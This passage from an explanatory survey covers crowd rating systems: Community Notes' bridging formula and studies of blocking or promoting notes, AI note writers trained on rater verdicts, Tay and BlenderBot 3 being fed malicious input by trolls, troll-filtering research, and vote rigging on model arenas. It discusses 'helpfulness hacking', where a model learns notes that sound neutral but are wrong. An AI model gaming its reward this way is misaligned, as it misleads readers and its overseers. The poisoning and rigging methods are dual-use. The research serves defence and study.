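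Both notes would pass the 84% rule. But for Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for blue raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for red ones, which matches every vote. The viewpoint term accounts for the whole difference between the camps, and the quality score of 0.2 is below the threshold. Another thousand blue votes wouldn't raise that score, because the formula already predicts them. Note B's votes don't depend on the camp, so the formula attributes them to quality rather than viewpoint.

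If no red raters had voted on Note A, the votes alone couldn't show whether it was a good note or just a blue one. The software settles such cases by penalizing numbers that are far from zero, and in 2022 the penalty on quality was five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. With only the blue votes, Note A's quality would come out at about 0.11. (The penalties also lower the figures in the table, to about 0.17 for Note A and 0.43 for Note B, so X would still display only Note B.)

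A single viewpoint number can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second number barely improved the predictions. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra numbers might lead the system to reward agreement between people who differ in, say, their sense of humor. The method also needs many people to rate the same notes, but chatbot users mostly rate answers that nobody else has seen.

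### How raters earn influence

To join Community Notes, a person must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept to the site's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can rate notes but can't write them until their "Rating Impact" score reaches five. Twitter introduced this score in 2022. It starts at zero and rises when a person's ratings match the eventual verdicts on notes.

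The original software also ran the formula twice. After the first run, it gave each note a provisional verdict and checked how often each rater had agreed with these verdicts. The second run, which decided what Twitter displayed, ignored all ratings from raters who had agreed less than 66% of the time. The software also excluded ratings from people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters.

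Raters can't improve their record by copying verdicts, because only ratings made before a note receives its verdict count. Twitter also delayed publishing the rating data by 48 hours, so nobody could look up how others had voted on a new note.

Slashdot similarly took votes away from moderators who often disagreed with everyone else. Community Notes compares raters with a verdict that already required agreement across viewpoints, so they can't earn a good record just by siding with the largest group. But a rater who points out a mistake that both sides have missed still loses standing.

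Raters who pass the filter may also differ in how carefully they judge. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the formula gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. They propose giving better raters more weight, partly to make manipulation harder.

### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula in surveys that showed Twitter users a misleading post with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by this type of formula made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Republicans rated the formula's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points more.

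The team had used the same survey to choose among several methods, which usually makes the chosen method look a little better than it is. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey included some notes that scored too low for Twitter to display, so the displayed notes may have done better. But it didn't retest the supermajority rule, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

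Twitter also ran a randomized test on the site itself, where people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. None of this shows that the notes were true, since people who usually disagree can share a mistake. The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite this study in their account of the system, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

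### Most notes never appear

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes, and only 7.9% had the "helpful" status that makes X display them. Another 4.0% had been judged unhelpful, and the other 88.1% had no verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later disappeared.

Disagreement is only part of the reason notes go without a verdict. Many also get too few ratings, a problem Slashdot had too. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer.

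The notes that do appear are often late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes reached helpful status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written, though a minority of very slow notes raised the average to 21.7 hours. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 10.4 hours between the post and the writing of the note.

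Writers may be getting discouraged. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. It also reports that 63% of writers who started in early 2023 were still active six months later, but only 44% of those who started in late 2024. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the nonprofit ISD-US, recommends rewarding contributors with statistics and achievement levels. As with Slashdot's karma, people might start treating these as a game.

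### Suppressing a good note

Requiring both sides to agree also gives each side some power to block notes. Truong and colleagues measured this power by running the published software on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. They used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as they are on X.

In the baseline test, the software withheld 30–40% of the helpful notes even though every rater was honest. The next test added bad raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the software withheld all the helpful notes. The software's filter removed most of the bad raters below that level, but above it they had shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer flagged them as unusual.

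A group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, the share needed to block 90% of the targeted notes could fall to 5%.

The number of people who make up 5% of raters depends on the subject. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 people. Few brigades are that large, but a much smaller one could make up 5% of the people who rate notes on a minor local election. The simulated bad raters also had an unrealistic advantage, because they could tell exactly which notes deserved to appear.

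### Promoting a bad one

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group gets X to display a note that doesn't deserve it. Four of them worked on Community Notes at X, and they ran their tests on a copy of the data, not the live site. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and below-median quality, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold. For all notes below the threshold, the figure was up to 31.6%. Fewer than ten ratings were never enough to lift a note already scored as unhelpful.

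The software infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, which leaves it open to manipulation. One group can run accounts that appear to disagree with each other, so that when those accounts agree on a particular note, it looks like agreement across viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers, if X had no other defenses. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's quality score, an unintended effect.

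X has other defenses. Its software looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero on the viewpoint scale, although a group with accounts on both sides could supply them.

In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings it had requested from contributors. X doesn't display a note that scores much worse among the contributors it asked than among everyone who chose to rate it. The group's accounts can influence this check only if X happens to ask them. If X asked 1% of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts. This is a calculated figure, and the defense could work better or worse in practice.

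Both studies probably understate how much the rest of the system helps against manipulation. Truong and colleagues concentrated on the formula and the original rater filter. Selvam and colleagues assumed that no honest people would respond to the attack, although a displayed note attracts more ratings and can lose its status. Still, real groups do try to manipulate Community Notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to its own report on a pro-Conservative influence operation there.

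### AI note writers

In June 2025, researchers from several universities and X proposed that language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them, to get more notes and get them sooner (Li, De and colleagues, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). They argued that readers trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes, not who writes them.

X admitted the first AI note writer on September 2, 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 practice notes. These test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive, and whether they address the post without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes it can write each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all notes counted. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The limit protects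 raters from having to review large numbers of bad notes. Wikipedia's editors have had to handle a similar problem by hand.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers get access to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and had less time to collect ratings.

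Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher quality score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant.

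### Training a writer on the raters' verdicts

Li and colleagues also proposed using the ratings to train the models, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Unlike an ordinary reward model, theirs would predict how various kinds of raters would each vote on a note, then use the predicted votes to estimate the quality term in the Community Notes formula. That estimate would be the reward. A note that delighted one camp and annoyed the other would earn little, however large the first camp was. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on how often scientists cite papers, which doesn't require opposing groups to agree.)

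X has since built something similar. Its Community Writer uses two versions of the Grok language model, one of them trained on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. Another trained model rejects drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. Once contributors can see a note, a separate program monitors its ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

Miller and colleagues, who built this writer, report that in June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. These results are impressive for the whole system, but they don't show how much the training contributed, because the writer also benefits from choosing promising posts, discarding weak drafts and deleting failures early, and the team didn't compare the trained Grok with ordinary Grok.

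Li and colleagues had raised several objections to their own proposal, and worried most about "helpfulness hacking," in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This would be a form of reward hacking, and requiring agreement between camps wouldn't prevent it if a note fooled both. Miller and colleagues measured helpful ratings, views and speed, none of which would reveal the problem.

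A model rewarded for offending nobody might also start writing everything in one bland style. Li and colleagues suggested giving it extra reward for unusual approaches. X's writer has a filter that compares each draft with recent successes and failures. The filter prevents repeated mistakes but could also discourage experiments.

So far, AI writers seem less likely to overwhelm the raters than feared. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that ended up helpful, compared with 17% for the best human writers. Part of this efficiency comes from deleting notes after as few as three ratings. A few hostile early raters might therefore get a good note deleted before anyone else sees it, much as early down-votes buried good comments on Slashdot.

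Human writers may be losing interest, as Li and colleagues feared. The number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. But if the Community Writer still supplied 52% of helpful notes in September 2026, all other writers together produced about 89 for every 100 produced a year earlier. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so the human total probably fell further.

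Control over the writing has also become more concentrated. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. People still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose among the notes that get written. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI's version, though some may never have noticed the post, and others may have stopped writing notes.

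## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots taught by anyone who talked to them

Community Notes screens people before they can rate anything, but Microsoft let anyone on Twitter talk to Tay, a chatbot it released there on March 23, 2016. Microsoft had built Tay to learn from those conversations.

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a good-natured young American woman. The company shut it down in less than 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, as Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky recount in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017).

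A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills," in an email quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized in a blog post for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets," as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In the post, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent."

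If a user wrote "repeat after me," Tay would post whatever the user told it to. The Verge looked through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written, according to the text of its report on Zeus News. Those copies don't show that Tay had learned anything from users.

Other tweets are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." A retrospective in the AI Incident Database cites this reply, which nobody had dictated, as an example of Tay absorbing the trolls' language. PromptRiskDB includes a similar account from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to which the repeated messages skewed the data Tay learned from.

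That is possible, but one strange reply is weak evidence for it. The sentence might also have come from text that Microsoft used to train Tay before the launch, and outsiders can't tell which without Tay's training records. According to Wikipedia, the public doesn't even know whether Microsoft built in the "repeat after me" behavior or Tay learned it from users. The repair would have depended on the answer. Microsoft could simply have disabled a built-in command, but to undo a learned behavior, it would have had to find and remove whatever Tay had learned it from.

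On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and Tay posted about drugs before the company took it offline again. Wolf and colleagues argue that developers have an extra duty of care when their software changes in response to the public. At a minimum, they should expect some of the public to be hostile.

### BlenderBot 3 and the people who talked to it

Meta did expect adversarial users when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online on August 5, 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as an example of what such users can do. Alongside the chatbot, they also published research on handling trolls. Adults in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3 on a public website and give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate," and the bot apologized.

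Meta collected BlenderBot 3 users' messages and ratings to train later versions in large batches, instead of updating the bot as people talked to it. This gave Meta's researchers time to look for trolls before training. A troll couldn't affect the next person's conversation, but could still damage a later version if the researchers missed the bad data. A separate safety program checked what users wrote and what the bot was about to answer, and the bot changed the subject if either looked offensive.

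The team paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge a sample of the public's messages. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and by majority vote they rated 31% of the messages poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. People who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write more. Slashdot had used people's past behavior to decide whom to trust, and this pattern suggested that a chatbot's developer could do the same.

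### How SafetyMix simulated trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark they called SafetyMix. It used real messages but simulated users, so the team knew exactly which labels were false. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers, about 10% of them unsafe. Half of the pool was ordinary. For the other half, the crowdworkers had tried to write messages that a program would misjudge, for example by being offensive without swearing.

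For each test, the team drew 200 messages and gave about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, who correctly labeled every message as safe or unsafe, and the other half were trolls. The team then trained a small language model on all these labels and had it classify 1,000 new messages. The error rate gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a model that labeled everything safe would have had an error rate of 50%.

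The trolls came in six types:

- Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls did the same, but with hard messages.
- Lazy trolls labeled 80% of their messages at random, so about half of those labels were right by luck.
- Safe trolls marked everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls marked everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls posted only hard, unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

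### Filtering by message, by user, or both

The filters all started by looking for labels that didn't fit the rest of the data. The software split the training messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeated this until every message had a prediction from a model that hadn't been trained on it.

The simplest filter removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all messages from any user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. A combined filter first removed the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

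Ju and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which scored each message partly on its own label and partly on the user's record:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability the model gave it. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the message itself counts, and the filter removes messages that score below a threshold.

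Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the model estimates a 70% chance that a message is unsafe. A helper marks it safe, so trust in this label is only 0.3. But trust in the helper's other labels averages 0.9, so the label scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 and the filter keeps it. If a troll whose other labels average 0.2 also marks the message safe, that label scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25 and the filter removes it.

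The rule can also keep a troll's good work. If the same troll correctly labels an obvious insult and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.55, just above the threshold. (Ju and colleagues later write that α = 0 ignores the user's record, which is the reverse of what their formula does. Shuster and colleagues describe a slightly different formula in which it would be true.)

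### What the filters achieved

The table shows the error rate after training, with half of the users trolls in every row but the first.

| Type of troll | No filter | By message | By user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
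| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%, and the combined filter lowered it to 12%. Even perfect removal left it at 8%, because the model had fewer messages to learn from. Removing whole users worked less well than removing single messages, because ordinary trolls labeled a fifth of their messages correctly and those were worth keeping.

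The combined filter also removed a lot of data that didn't come from trolls. Against ordinary trolls it caught 83% of the troll data, but 46% of what it removed was not troll data. This did little harm in SafetyMix, where the helpers were always right and every question had a correct answer. The benchmark included no honest people with unusual opinions, so it couldn't show how many of them such a filter would remove.

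Every filter raised the error rate against gaslight trolls, from 21% to at least 28%. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no hard messages with correct labels, so nothing in it contradicted the trolls. Filtering by message caught only 12% of the troll data, and 71% of what it removed was not troll data. One other method kept all the data but blended each user's label with the model's own prediction during training, and the error rate stayed at 21%.

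The 38% for removing whole users is puzzling. By the team's count, that filter removed 63% of the troll data and nothing else, which should have helped. The lack of correctly labeled hard messages explains why filters miss gaslight trolls, but not why removing so many of them would hurt.

Ju and colleagues consider gaslight trolls realistic, and they are probably right. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into saying something vile and then gives it a thumbs-up is acting much like a gaslight troll. If no honest user has tried a similar prompt, no honest ratings will contradict the troll's.

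The team also tried the soft rule on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. The rule identified messages that crowdworkers considered poor more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone. These messages had no labels from users, so the test couldn't show how well the rule detects false ratings. Ju and colleagues studied only a single round of learning, so they don't know whether mistakes would build up over repeated updates. They suggested, but didn't test, that helpful users might police trolls as Wikipedia's editors do.

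### What the public's ratings were worth

Meta then used the data to build an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. It classified 26% of them as adversarial because the safety program had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

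Many people who were nasty to the bot still rated it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those with no rating. In standard conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Likes from adversarial users were less informative, but the replies they liked still tended to be better, and their complaints that a reply was off topic were about as accurate as anyone else's. A developer who threw out every rating from a hostile conversation would lose a lot of usable data.

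The crowdworkers disagreed with users more often about bad replies, approving 53% of those that users had marked nonsensical. Trolls can't be the main reason, because the figure was higher in standard conversations (54%) than in adversarial ones (48%). Some users may have been careless or hard to please. Others presumably knew what they had meant to ask, while a crowdworker reading the conversation later had to guess.

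The team used the ratings to train reward models, which had to predict whether crowdworkers would consider a message good.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, after filtering by user | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering by user improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Ratings from paid crowdworkers improved it far more, although there were only about a quarter as many (22,928, compared with 94,428 from users). The comparison somewhat favors the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. A reward model trained on users' ratings might be better at predicting what users want.

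Human judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3. Most of this improvement can't be attributed to troll filtering, though, because BlenderBot 3x's reward model also learned from the crowdworkers' ratings and from existing collections of safe and unsafe text.

### When most of the raters are trolls

The SafetyMix filters work only if honest users set the pattern that the model learns. If most users are trolls who agree with one another, the honest users will look suspicious. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a solution from essay grading, where several people grade the same essay and some are stricter than others.

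Ilagan had several simulated users label each message and then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that uses only these labels, not the text of the messages. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, and that each user has a fixed probability of marking messages in each group safe. The software starts with a guess about which messages belong together and uses it to estimate each user's probabilities. It then uses those estimates to improve the grouping, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

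Suppose 70% of messages are safe. Helpers label messages correctly 90% of the time, and trolls label them incorrectly 90% of the time. One helper marks a message unsafe, and two trolls mark it safe. A majority vote would call it safe. Latent class analysis compares how likely these three labels would be in each case:

- If the message is safe: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0007
- If the message is unsafe: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2187

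The probability that the message is unsafe is 0.2187 / (0.2187 + 0.0007), or 99.7%. The trolls' labels helped produce the right answer because someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right. Ilagan therefore recommends keeping such trolls' data instead of removing it.

The labels alone aren't enough to tell which group is safe, because they would look the same if the helpers and trolls swapped roles. Ilagan assumed the larger group was safe, which is reasonable as long as the chatbot behaves well most of the time.

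In the tests, 50 simulated users labeled 200 messages, with five users assigned to each message. The method recovered the correct labels very accurately even when 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, and it always beat a majority vote in that case. But when 90% of users were trolls who mostly labeled at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because random labels contain no pattern to detect. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' filters.

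Real trolls could break the method's assumptions. It assumes that each user has fixed habits, so it would accept false labels from someone who lies about only one subject and labels everything else honestly. It also assumes that users' errors are independent, but members of a brigade may copy one another. Ilagan presents the method as a defense against coordinated attacks, yet the simulated trolls made their errors independently.

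The method needs at least twice as many messages as users, and every user must have used both labels. Gaslight trolls never mark anything unsafe, so the software would have to leave them out, along with any honest user who saw only safe messages. Each message also needed five labels, so each of Ilagan's users had to label about 20 messages instead of about four. Chatbot users might also not want strangers checking their conversations.

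An earlier theoretical result gives another way to decide which group of raters to believe. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a crowd in which only a fraction *r* of the raters are reliable and the rest may do anything, including lie. It proves that having a trusted manager personally check a few items is enough to pick out nearly all the good items while letting in only a small share of bad ones. Neither the manager nor any rater has more to do when the crowd and the collection grow together. But the number of ratings the guarantee requires from each person grows roughly as 1/*r*³, so halving the share of reliable raters multiplies that number by about eight.

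### What later researchers kept and changed

The SafetyMix experiments used a classifier with 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their exact error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since planted dishonest ratings in the training of much larger language models. The idea of estimating how far to trust each rater remains more relevant, but newer studies mostly address careless or inconsistent raters, not trolls.

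Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a method much like Ilagan's to preference data. Their software estimates how often each annotator picks the better of two responses, infers which response is better, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. On one dataset, this raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate of a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved on another test.

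Huang and colleagues found only two suitable public datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and one of those didn't identify the annotators. In the other, the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labeled very few pairs, so there was too little evidence to assess their reliability. Most chatbot users would be just as hard to assess, since they rarely rate anything.

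Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to judge users who never rate the same responses. The chatbot shows each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, without revealing which is which. Someone who reads carefully should choose the stronger model more often. If careful people prefer it with probability *m*, a user with attentiveness *a*, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

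1/2 + *a* × (*m* − 1/2)

With *m* at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. After enough choices, the software can tell them apart. Cai and Li simulated 400 users making 50 choices each. Removing the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 60% to 64%. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then look identical.

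This method would not stop a competent troll. The formula has no score for someone who deliberately chooses the worse response, and a troll could earn a high score by rating honestly most of the time. The method also assumes that careful users all prefer the stronger model equally often. When this isn't true, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, because otherwise a careful user whose work suits the weaker model would look careless.

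In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how much such filtering can change the results. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency also leaned in a particular direction, so a larger crowd wouldn't simply cancel it out. The flips alone don't prove that the new verdicts were better, so a developer would have to check that separately before deciding whom to remove.

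## Model arenas: public votes that rank language models

A model arena is a website where the public compares models from competing companies, and the votes produce a public ranking. People who rated BlenderBot 3, by contrast, were helping Meta improve one chatbot. The best-known arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and is now Arena.

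### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model. It then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

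Models near the top have very similar scores. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

A high rank is worth money because customers and investors treat it as evidence of quality. The ranking has also made Arena valuable. In June, Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

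A campaign to move a model up one place on Arena may only have to shift its score by a few points, so Arena may be less safe than its vote count suggests. It has more than five million votes on text answers alone, whereas a few hundred people could swing a Usenet ballot.

### Why votes on other models count

People can help a model by voting in matches between other models, as well as by voting for it directly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain this through the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Earlier research found that Bradley-Terry scores combine the preferences of different voters in much the same way. A model's place depends on how well it does on average against all the others, so it can rank above a rival that beats it head to head.

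Suppose an arena has three models, and each pair meets 100 times. Seven people who prefer B's answers to C's vote for C anyway.

| | Honest votes | After seven people switch |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 62–38 | 55–45 |
| **Total wins for A** | 108 | 108 |
| **Total wins for B** | 114 | 107 |
| **Total wins for C** | 78 | 85 |

When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks models by total wins. B leads on the honest votes. After the switch, A leads, even though B still beats A head to head and none of the seven switched votes involved A.

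Adding a model can have the same effect even when every vote is honest. If we add model D to the original honest votes, and D loses 70–30 to A and 60–40 to B, A now has 178 wins and B has 174.

In a real arena, some pairs meet much more often than others, so the formula also accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Votes that raise C's rating therefore also raise the rating of any model that has done well against C.

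### How far a model can move

Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of manipulation using about 100,000 real LMArena votes covering 55 models, and measured how many places each model could gain.

| Method | What they added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes, cast to help one model | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
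| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suit the model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Strategic voting helped the most models, with 23 of the 55 rising more than ten places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total. The 45-place gain was exceptional. Only nine models rose more than ten places when the team combined copies with prompts. Models just below a closely scored group were the easiest to raise, because a small increase in score took them past several others at once.

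Strategic prompting is harder to call cheating, since every vote can be sincere. Someone who wants to help a model that is good at Croatian can ask questions only in Croatian and vote for the better answer. In the simulation, one of Meta's Llama models rose from 38th to 23rd this way. Arena could look for a sudden burst of Croatian, but prompts grouped by traits such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well and would be harder to notice.

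Some of these gains probably depended on luck in the original data. To simulate extra prompting in a chosen language, the team copied old votes, and the gains tended to be larger in languages with fewer recorded votes. If a model had won by luck in 20 Croatian matches, copying would have repeated those lucky results thousands of times. The team also gave copied models exactly the same results as the originals, whereas a real copy would receive new votes.

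This may help explain why Hays and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion about added models. They prove that a new competitor has little effect on any other model's chance of coming first if all votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula and each pair of models has many votes. Real votes don't follow the formula perfectly, because a model can do unusually well against a particular opponent, as A did against D.

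Even without manipulation, rankings can also depend on which models are included. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced some of these shifts, but not all.

For ethical reasons, the team did not try to manipulate rankings on the live site. Their dataset was similar in size to Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search. The number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking grew roughly in proportion to the total, so 2% of the votes in the main text ranking would be about 100,000. A large arena is therefore harder to manipulate, but only because it takes more votes.

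### Rigged votes in a larger arena

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) worked with a copy of 1.7 million votes on 129 models. They found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, slightly over 1% of the total, a model rose about ten places on average.

Most of that gain came from matches between other models. When the simulated attackers voted only in their own model's matches, they gained about four places with the same effort, because each model appeared in only 1% or 2% of matches. When their model never appeared at all, voting on the others still raised it by five or six places. But most of the tested models were small or old, and well down the ranking.

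Moving a leading model can take far more work. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), working with Arena's developers, simulated attackers who voted only when their chosen model appeared. Raising one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but getting that many chances to vote took about 206,000 prompts. A website can easily detect or slow down that much traffic.

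Both studies assumed that attackers could usually work out which model had written an answer, and both found that this was often possible. Hiding the models' names therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

### Rankings that rest on a handful of votes

A ranking can be fragile even if everybody votes honestly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model.

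| Data | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Each vote may have been a careless click, or the voter may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer.

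This is a worst case, because the software searched for the most influential votes. Removing two random votes would almost certainly not change the ranking. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, even though the ranking placed one above the other.

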